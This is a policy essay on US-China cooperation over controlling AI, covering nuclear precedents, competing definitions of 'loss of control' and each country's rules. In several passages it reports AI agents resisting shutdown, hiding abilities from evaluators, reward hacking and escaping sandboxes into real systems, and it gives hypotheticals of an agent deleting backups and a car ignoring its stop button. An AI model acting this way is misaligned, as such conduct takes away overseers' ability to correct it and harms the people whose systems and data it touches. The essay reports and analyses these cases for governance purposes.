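The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left Russia with enormous stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium, and nuclear laboratories that were short of money. Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million in the first year on securing and dismantling former Soviet weapons, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. From 1992 American and Russian weapons scientists also visited each other's laboratories and worked together directly, an arrangement known as *lab-to-lab* cooperation. In 1994, as part of the wider effort, an American team removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected site in Kazakhstan.

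Much of the lab-to-lab work consisted of installing alarms, detectors and measuring instruments, and setting up records that would show if material went missing. Better fences and accurate inventories protect uranium from theft without revealing how to build a more powerful bomb. Hecker, who helped to start the programme, credits American assistance with sparing Russia a "nuclear security nightmare".

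The laboratories began working together after the Cold War, when Russia was poor, in turmoil and unusually open to American help. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) presents this cooperation as a model for AI, but describes it as Cold War work between governments that remained rivals. The programme shows that former enemies can cooperate on control soon after one of them has collapsed, but it is weaker evidence that two confident powers can do so while competing.

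The contacts with Chinese laboratories are a better test, and they went worse. The State Department approved them in 1994 but limited them to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, which excluded the weapons-safety work that had interested the Chinese laboratories. Officials from six American agencies supervised the contacts. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

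A year later the programme was over. A congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads, and newspapers reported a suspected breach at Los Alamos. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that Chinese spies had obtained classified information, which had probably helped China's weapons programme. It thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones. The panel also asked for a separate assessment of the scientific contacts, noting their possible value for safety and control. By then few members of Congress wanted to hear about that value, and Beijing cut off contact with the American laboratories.

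In late 2003 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, Linton Brooks, wrote to propose restarting cooperation with China. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree only that it had been legal. The weapons laboratories never resumed their partnership.

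Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. In 2016 they opened a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing. Hecker believes this work greatly improved security at every Chinese nuclear site, including military ones. He helped build the programme, which gives him a reason to judge it favourably, and he says the Americans are unsure how much the military side adopted. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. American and Chinese experts still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

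The China programme ended because of an unrelated accusation, even though none of its techniques made a bomb stronger. Choosing harmless techniques makes sharing safer but does little to protect the cooperation from politics.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL case to suggest that the United States may again want to keep a competitor safer out of self-interest. The comparison has some merit, but the differences between the two cases are large.

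Permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, only have to restrain people. Controls on an AI agent must also restrain the agent itself, because it may work around a restriction that keeps it from completing its task. The nuclear precedent is therefore most useful for preventing theft and misuse. It is a weaker guide to preventing loss of control, against which engineers do not yet have a reliable safeguard.

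Better control also makes AI more valuable, because customers and armies want a model that follows instructions and stays on task. If an American laboratory taught a Chinese company how to keep an agent within its limits for a week, the company could sell a better agent. RAND therefore warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer must not advance its capabilities, and suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation. But a Chinese developer might then learn that a danger exists without learning how to prevent it.

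In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) likens today's interest in frontier AI safety to the Cold War interest in avoiding accidental escalation. But he points out that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value. Neither country is likely to give up AI that finds unknown software flaws, for example. The superpowers did not face this difficulty with permissive action links (PALs), because neither wanted its bombs to go off without permission.

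The US government also has less power to share or withhold methods for controlling AI than it had with nuclear weapon locks in 1962. Kennedy could order the locks because his government owned the bombs and paid the laboratories that designed them. Private companies now develop most of the methods for controlling frontier models. A president who wanted to give one of these methods to China might need the company's consent, and the company could often publish it without asking the president.

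Unlike a lock built into a bomb, software can be copied to thousands of developers in a day, and no one can take it back. This is an advantage for a purely protective tool, since every developer could use it. But if a tool also makes models more capable, sharing it with one Chinese laboratory may make it available to everyone. Software safeguards can also be easier to remove than a lock deep inside a warhead, especially from open-weight models.

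Leaders also knew what nuclear weapons could do. President Truman set up presidential control over their use after seeing the terrible effects of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020). There has been no comparable disaster from losing control of AI, so officials have to judge the danger from forecasts and small incidents, such as the break-ins by test agents in 2026. Still, China's interest in locks on its nuclear weapons grew after a political crisis in which no weapon went off, so a bad scare at home may be enough to interest officials in controlling AI.

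In *Beyond the AI Race*, the Tsinghua scholar Xiao takes encouragement from the hotlines and arms control agreements of the Cold War, but warns that one country may now mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and that the speed of these systems leaves little time to check. Xiao also stresses how much AI developers in different countries still depend on shared supply chains, talent and open-source software, which the American and Soviet bomb programmes did not. This interdependence makes AI safety methods easier to spread and harder for a government to keep from a rival.

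Some people reject the nuclear comparison altogether. They argue that AI is more like electricity than a bomb, because it is a general technology with many ordinary uses, and that control is part of what makes the product work, like the brakes on a car. They also say that talk of locks encourages officials to look for a single device that would make AI safe, and to classify information that engineers ought to discuss openly.

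This objection is persuasive against treating the PAL as a model for transferring technology. It is weaker against what McNaughton did, which was to tell a rival that a safeguard existed and why his government wanted it. An American official could explain just as publicly how the country's developers isolate dangerous agents during tests, without sharing the code. Chinese engineers could then decide whether to build something similar, without having to trust an American product.

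## The Tsinghua glossary and the meaning of "loss of control"

American and Soviet officials hardly needed to debate what counted as an unauthorised nuclear launch. Loss of control of an AI system is harder to recognise, because an agent can break one rule while following all the others, or go wrong for days before anyone checks. American and Chinese leaders who promise to prevent it may therefore mean different things.

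### A dialogue about words

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Diplomats call such talks between scholars and former officials *Track 2*, and talks between governments *Track 1*. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds and three reports from each side on AI terms by June 2026.

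R. David Edelman, who takes part in the dialogue for Brookings, explains in its *From Geneva* (2026) that mutual interest keeps the dialogue going although the two governments do not trust each other. Participants can try out ideas that officials have no time to develop, and either government can disown the results. The glossaries are therefore not binding.

Comparing vocabularies before talks is still useful, because scholars can at least warn negotiators which words will cause trouble. Edelman's colleague Ryan Hass, also a former US official, calls the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China "shambolic", partly because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

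### Li Qiang's definition

"Loss of control", in Chinese *shikong* (失控), has its own entry in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at China University of Political Science and Law (not the Chinese premier of the same name), wrote the entry. Li found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature, so he began with ordinary usage, in which loss of control means the absence of control. To control something, people must be able to assess it accurately and adjust what it does.

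Li distinguishes two dimensions of loss of control. In one, the system departs from established rules or human intentions. In the other, people lose the ability to manage it. Under the proposed definition, an AI system is out of control if either it does not operate according to the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

That "or" makes the definition very broad. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turning but halts on command meets only the first condition. The self-driving car that ignores its stop button to get a sick passenger to hospital meets only the second, because it is doing what its designers wanted. If Li had written "and", neither case would count, although many researchers fear machines like the car, which do what their designers wanted but can't be stopped. With "or", both cases count, but so does almost any software fault, since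 even a chatbot that gets a sum wrong has failed to do what people intended.

The first condition also doesn't specify whose intentions matter. A Chinese chatbot that gives a frank answer about the Tiananmen crackdown may be doing what its user wants even though its regulator forbids it. Li's list of measures against loss of control includes filters that keep a model's answers compliant as well as safe, so a Chinese official could plausibly treat a politically forbidden answer as a small loss of control.

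Li also gives the example of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In this case a terrorist learns from a model how to make a weapon, which English speakers would probably call misuse. The knowledge is no longer under control, but the model may work exactly as designed.

### From self-aware machines to disobedient agents

Li took the weapons example from the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the Chinese standards committee TC260 published in September 2025. Li also used the framework's description of AI escaping human control as a reference for the definition. In that description, AI makes a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence, obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, until it competes with humanity for control. Most of this was already in the framework's first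 version in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The second version added the sudden leap and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

The scenario is much narrower than Li's definition, which would also cover the lost delivery robot. The scenario also mentions self-awareness, which is unhelpful because an agent can copy itself to another computer without being conscious. Engineers can also check for copying far more easily than for consciousness.

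TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is closer to what engineers have observed. The committee describes models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It now warns of agents' "behavioural loss of control", though it still lists escape from human control among the possible wider effects of AI. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, connects the new emphasis to the growing abilities of agents, whose actions online now have consequences in the physical world.

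### Two narrower definitions

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more narrowly than Li does. According to *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the report defines full loss of control as a system being beyond effective human control, with control extremely difficult or impossible to regain. The table takes its American definition from Kelly and colleagues, who do not speak for the US government.

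| Source | What counts as loss of control | Does a fault count if people can easily stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| CISS | The system departs from intended objectives, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, summarised by Lianhe Zaobao | The system is beyond effective human control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible | No |
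| Kelly and colleagues | AI is too autonomous and capable for people to reliably oversee and correct | No |

These definitions classify an incident from July 2026 differently. AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got around their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. By Li's definition, this was a loss of control as soon as it began, because nobody intended a break-in. It was not one by the international report's definition, since OpenAI afterwards isolated the models involved. The American wording could support either answer. The agents escaped correction for a time, but one escape does not prove that people can no longer reliably correct such systems.

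The disagreement does not closely follow national lines. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that existing definitions vary widely in scope and timescale. It proposes grading cases as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control, based on how severe the loss is and how long it lasts. Such a scale would let both sides keep their definitions. Li's wrong turnings would go at the bottom and the international report's irrecoverable systems at the top, and negotiators could then argue about which grade triggers each duty.

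### An analogy from the law of war

Li also looks to international law, in which courts have had to decide when a state is responsible for fighters it supports. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. It ruled that this support alone did not make Washington responsible for the rebels' crimes, because responsibility required *effective control* of the operations in which they committed them. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test for organised armed groups. A state has *overall control* of such a group if it supports the group with money, training or equipment and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions.

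In Li's strict version, the first test requires proof that the state directly ordered the act. Li suggests that lawyers could apply both tests to AI by replacing the armed group with an AI system.

Suppose a company gives an agent the passwords to all its servers and tells it to cut the computing bill, and the agent deletes the backups of a customer database to save on storage costs. The company had overall control, since it equipped the agent and planned its work, but it did not have effective control in Li's sense, since nobody ordered the deletion.

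Neither answer settles whether people were in control in the sense that matters for safety. If a technician noticed the deletion and could stop it with one click, people were in control, even though no one had ordered that step. They were not in control if the agent had locked the technician out, even though the company had equipped the agent and set its task. Requiring an order for every step would also defeat the purpose of using an agent.

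The analogy is more useful for assigning blame after the fact, which is the purpose of the legal tests. Under the overall-control test, a developer could not deny responsibility for a break-in just because no employee had ordered it. Blaming a government would also require showing that the agent acted for the state, since an American or Chinese company's agent does not automatically do so.

### What *anquan* covers

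Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. A translator has to choose between them, and an English reader may not realise that there was a choice. On the cover of Framework 3.0, *anquan* becomes "safety" in the English title but "security" in the committee's name, as part of the word "cybersecurity".

*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, notes that the framework covers ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and cultural diversity as well as the dangers that concern Americans. TC260 also lists export controls by "individual countries" among AI's inherent *anquan* risks, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. If an American official agreed to reduce all "AI safety risks", the Chinese text might give Beijing grounds to complain about US chip policy.

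The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), has several meanings too. The *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project, notes that control in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the last sense, an American chip that works perfectly may still not be controllable, because the US government can cut off the supply.

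*Shikong* is more specific. The DigiChina contributor thought Xi most likely meant AI systems going wrong when he used the term in July 2026, but was not sure that China's leaders worry about alignment in the way Western researchers do. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that studies the risk of AI takeover, presents the same speech more hopefully, as evidence that China wants to coordinate.

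### Is the convergence real?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, warned in 2025 that Western readers were seeing an "imagined convergence". His main example is a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had read the pledge as a surprising consensus with American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks.

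Colville compared the pledge with China's 2025 standard on training data and test questions. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standard, which put violations of "core socialist values" first on its list of risks. He also reported an experiment in which three Chinese chatbots were asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Those from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's named some but also praised the government's work.

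This is good evidence that Chinese companies accept political censorship as part of *anquan*. It is weaker evidence about the pledge, because a company can censor its chatbot and also fear losing control of its agents.

Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, is the other main target of the criticism. He had argued that *anquan* was beginning to cover international concerns about catastrophic AI. A year before Colville's article, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) acknowledged "linguistic pitfalls" but still saw a significant shift among Chinese scientists and officials. One of its examples is Wen Gao, a laboratory director and Peking University dean, who in 2021 co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence and the technical measures needed to control it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, published after Colville's article, Sheehan and Singer (2025)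 found growing concern about loss of control in Framework 2.0. In effect, they answer that the Chinese idea of *anquan* has expanded to include these dangers while still covering political ones.

Framework 3.0 has since strengthened Sheehan's side of the argument. A model that disables its own shutdown script is the same problem in English and Chinese, and translation can't make it a dispute about socialist values. Western ideas also reach Chinese readers directly. In January 2026 a popular technology account on WeChat summarised an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after he published it, and AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) calls the summary faithful and earnest. But Colville is still right about the broader word, *anquan*. When a Chinese company or ministry promises AI *anquan* without giving details, Western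 readers should assume the promise includes censorship.

### How Chinese experts rank the danger

Two governments can agree on what loss of control means and still differ in how much they worry about it. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes two small surveys, in early 2024 and early 2026, in which he asked influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. The effect on jobs ranked sixth out of seven in 2024. In 2026 it ranked second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk.

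Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". Each had only about a dozen participants, he did not choose them at random, and they may not have said what they really believed. A ranking also shows only the order of people's worries, so concern about catastrophe could have grown between the two surveys while concern about jobs grew faster. The second survey came before the break-ins of summer 2026 and Xi's July speech.

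The reason for the change may matter more than the ranking. Several Chinese policy experts told Sheehan that officials began to take job losses seriously after an outcry in Wuhan in 2024, when a taxi company complained that robotaxis were taking drivers' livelihoods. If a local dispute could change officials' priorities, a frightening incident with an AI agent could probably push loss of control up the list as quickly.

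Other accounts mostly agree that Chinese experts recognise the danger but spend less time on it than Americans. A participant in unofficial talks writes in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that the Chinese side is mainly concerned with chip restrictions, content rules, copyright and other existing problems, while the Americans talk about models that deceive people or escape control. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". One exception is the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan, who told the newsletter Pekingnology that loss of control is the most concerning of the three main kinds of AI risk, ahead of misuse and wider effects on society.

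A lower priority would not stop China from signing an agreement, but it would limit what China would concede. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Chinese officials may therefore agree on how to describe a runaway agent long before they agree to build fewer or weaker AI agents.

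### Which words would matter in an agreement

Negotiators could leave some of these differences unresolved, including whether AI might become self-aware and whether to call the technology "AI" or "Super Intelligence". The White House uses the second term in a text that Lee (2026) discusses in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

Li's "or" would matter a lot if the two governments promised to tell each other about every loss of control. Under the broad definition, they would have to report many minor faults, and a serious warning could get lost among them. Under the international report's definition, a government could stay silent until control was nearly impossible to regain, when a warning would be of little use.

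The scope of *anquan* would matter in any clause that created a duty. The Chinese side could use the word to bring export controls under the clause, and the American side could unintentionally endorse the censorship of chatbots. Terrorists' use of AI to make weapons is an easier problem. Both governments want to prevent it, so they could give it its own clause and avoid arguing about whether *shikong* includes it.

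The two language versions would also need careful comparison. Even Li's bilingual entry has a discrepancy in a passage based on Framework 2.0. In English, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for a possible loss of control, while the Chinese has them test regularly, with no word for "required". This is a small slip in a glossary, but a similar one in an agreement could determine whether a company had broken a rule.

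The safest wording would describe events. For example, the governments could agree to act when an agent enters a computer system or copies itself to an outside machine without permission, or keeps working after an authorised person has told it to stop. TC260's frameworks already describe all three behaviours, and American developers test for them. Engineers in either country could look for them in a system's logs without first agreeing on what "control" or *anquan* means.

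## Domestic rules on controllability in China and the United States

By December 2026, China and the United States had each adopted some rules for keeping AI under control, without any agreement between them. Such rules are better evidence of what worries a government than a definition it has signed, because its own companies must spend time and money following them, while signing takes little of either.

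### China's voluntary framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, pairs risks with countermeasures. To prevent loss of control, it recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. Sheehan and Singer report that it also proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control lets a person halt it with a single command.

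Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and operators should keep logs so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. The advice on open-weight models is much thinner, although developers cannot shut down copies that other people are running. TC260 recommends better assessment of how flaws spread from a published model to others built on it, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

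None of this is binding. The official announcement describes the framework as a technical document, and Sheehan and Singer compare it to voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for such standards four months after the first framework, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect in 2025. Framework 2.0 introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risk.

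Framework 3.0, from September 2026, isn't mandatory either. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. A company that ignored it wouldn't break any law but might have to explain itself. TC260 also describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority, so regulators probably won't use the framework to hold back the industry.

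### Chinese rules for agents

In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw prompted a surge of official attention to agent safety in China, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Xinhua reported in *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw in two weeks of April.

On 8 May three agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's main internet regulator, issued guidelines on AI agents. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, users should know which decisions an agent makes itself and keep the final say. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive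 AI Agent Regulations* adds that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, registration with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The authorities also plan to give agents digital IDs so that investigators can trace an action to a particular agent.

The same guidelines set a target of 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027. Beijing evidently thinks it can spread agents quickly and still control them, but regulators with an adoption target have a reason to be lenient.

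China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a Chinese report that proposes eight more standards. That report deals mostly with everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

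An appendix to Framework 3.0, which OhmyNews likens to personnel management, suggests what such standards may contain. Under it, each agent has its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk actions. When operators retire an agent, they cancel its credentials and shut down any leftover processes. These ordinary security practices would prevent some accidents, since an agent without access to the backup server can't delete the backups to save money. They would be less effective against a capable agent that finds a flaw in its isolation, as test agents did in 2026.

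### From guidance to law

China has no general AI law. Its revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that this article is in a chapter on what the state itself will do. In May a vice minister of justice promised comprehensive AI legislation, as Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported. In October the Party and the cabinet called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026).

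On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the agency was speeding up the legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that Wang also wants developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that tolerate some mistakes.

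Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to assess the services' security and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This gives regulators a strong tool, because registration works in practice as permission to launch. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules. But those rules cover services for the public, and the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during companies' own tests, so a check at launch would have come too late.

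In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of advanced AI, partly to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that these would cover the core technology of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on data the state considers important, and of models that rank among the world's top ten. Open-source technology would face lighter rules. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters already have to register deals involving such technology while the ministry consults on the list. The ministry's "human control" is partly the Chinese state's control over a valuable technology. An export licence might keep a dangerous model away from criminals abroad, but it does not affect whether the model obeys its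 operators.

### What Chinese laboratories do

Some Chinese developers go further than the law requires. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk management framework for frontier models with Concordia AI. The framework covers loss of control and sets thresholds beyond which developers should suspend development or deployment.

Companies have mostly taken narrower steps. In 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, Moonshot had curbed its Kimi models' offensive hacking, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release is especially useful for an open-weight model, because testers may find a problem before the developer publishes weights it can't recall. DeepSeek worked on *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a high score.

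Concordia AI also tests frontier models. In the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. That month, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese companies therefore face the same control problem as American ones, and so far they have made more progress on preventing misuse than on preventing loss of control.

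### American state laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so states have written the first binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

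Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law.

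California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. China's launch rules don't cover internal use.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law, SB0315, takes effect the same month and requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. The audits would go further than California's approach, which mostly relies on developers to assess themselves. These laws may not last, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

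### Secret tests and three bills

On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for frontier models. The administration has not published the framework, and people have sued for its release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the evaluation process as classified and focused on cyber risks. The evaluations may therefore not show officials whether a model stops when told to.

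The process is also less voluntary than it sounds, and the Center for American Progress calls it "de facto licensing". The government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which kept them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models are exempt from the framework, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models.

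The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, as a company in a stag hunt would if it doubted that the others would hold back.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act does not include binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies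 and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The table compares the rules and practices in place, with planned ones marked.

| | China | US states | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test? | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Large frontier developers (California); independent auditors (Illinois, from 2028) | No one by law; companies volunteer |
| For what? | Mostly forbidden content; the 2026 guidelines add control of agents | Catastrophic risks, including escape from control | Mostly cyber risks |
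| Who sees the result? | The CAC | The public sees summaries; California also receives summaries on internal use | Government agencies, in secret |
| Who can stop a release? | The CAC | No regulator under California's law, though fines can follow | No general power, but the government has used export controls |
| What must companies report? | Illegal content they discover; disclosure of AI risks and incidents is planned | Serious safety incidents | No general duty |

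China has more power to stop a product, but the questions California asks are more relevant to loss of control. Neither country yet has a regulator with both clear legal power to block a frontier model and a public duty to test whether people can control it. Asia Society finds that several American agencies help govern frontier AI but none is clearly responsible for evaluations or release decisions, and that China has a similar problem.

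### How much the documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. These included laws, standards, official guidance and 16 company papers, mostly from 2023 or later. The researchers read them line by line in the original languages, extracted 430 passages and sorted them by type of risk and method of governance. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their own differences by discussion.

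They rated overlap as strong if most of the material showed the same understanding and moderate if there were also important differences.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |

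The strong overlap between Chinese and American documents is mostly on matters that any regulator of consumer products would care about. They agree less on dangerous capabilities, which include loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but much more discussion of this in American documents.

The same test can have different purposes. A Chinese state-linked institute put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. This approach checks whether an answer is forbidden, so a model could pass by refusing to discuss dangerous chemicals at all. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for assessing how much a model would add to someone's ability to make a chemical weapon, which also requires evaluators to measure what the model can do.

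Documents cannot show whether anyone enforces them, or how much a government would give up for the goals in them. The study counts both a sentence in an Alibaba white paper and a legal duty as passages. It is also partly out of date. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, so they could not include any of the three TC260 frameworks, which would probably have strengthened the overlap on loss of control. Many of the American passages come from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers also excluded state and provincial rules, so a repeat using the same method would miss California's law.

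### Learning from a rival's rules

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and would treat any binding agreement as a bonus. In the game with invented numbers, governments behave this way when they think the risk is high. When they think it is medium, they also need reassurance about each other, and Sheehan thinks dialogue can provide some. He argues that leaders who have no information about the other side's safeguards will assume that it has none and is racing recklessly. American officials need not believe Chinese promises, but they can usually tell in a long technical conversation whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about a risk.

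Sheehan also thinks the two countries can learn from each other's rules. China has built a system of mandatory registration, testing and expert-written standards without dramatically slowing its AI industry. He doesn't want the United States to copy that system, since many parts conflict with free speech and American limits on state power over companies. But Chinese policy experts readily borrow American ideas, and he thinks Americans could borrow from China too. The United States might adopt China's digital IDs for agents, for instance, and China might adopt California's reports on the internal use of models.

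Domestic rules can meet a rival's demands without negotiation. Before the September talks, Chinese state television asked whether the United States should subject its own companies to third-party audits before asking China to restrict Chinese models. The Center for American Progress notes that Illinois had already passed a law requiring such audits.

The main objection is that Chinese rules serve content control first. Sheehan accepts that this was the aim of the early rules, and he and Singer call political content the core driver of China's binding AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can use the same power to stop a dangerous agent or a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen. An American agency with the same power over chatbots would probably lose in court, and a president could abuse that power.

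A regulator that has spent years checking models' answers may also be poorly prepared to check whether an agent will escape. Sheehan and Singer thought in 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks. A state-led safety benchmark announced in July 2026 still addressed concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Another state-backed benchmark has expanded to cover frontier risks, so the gap may be closing.

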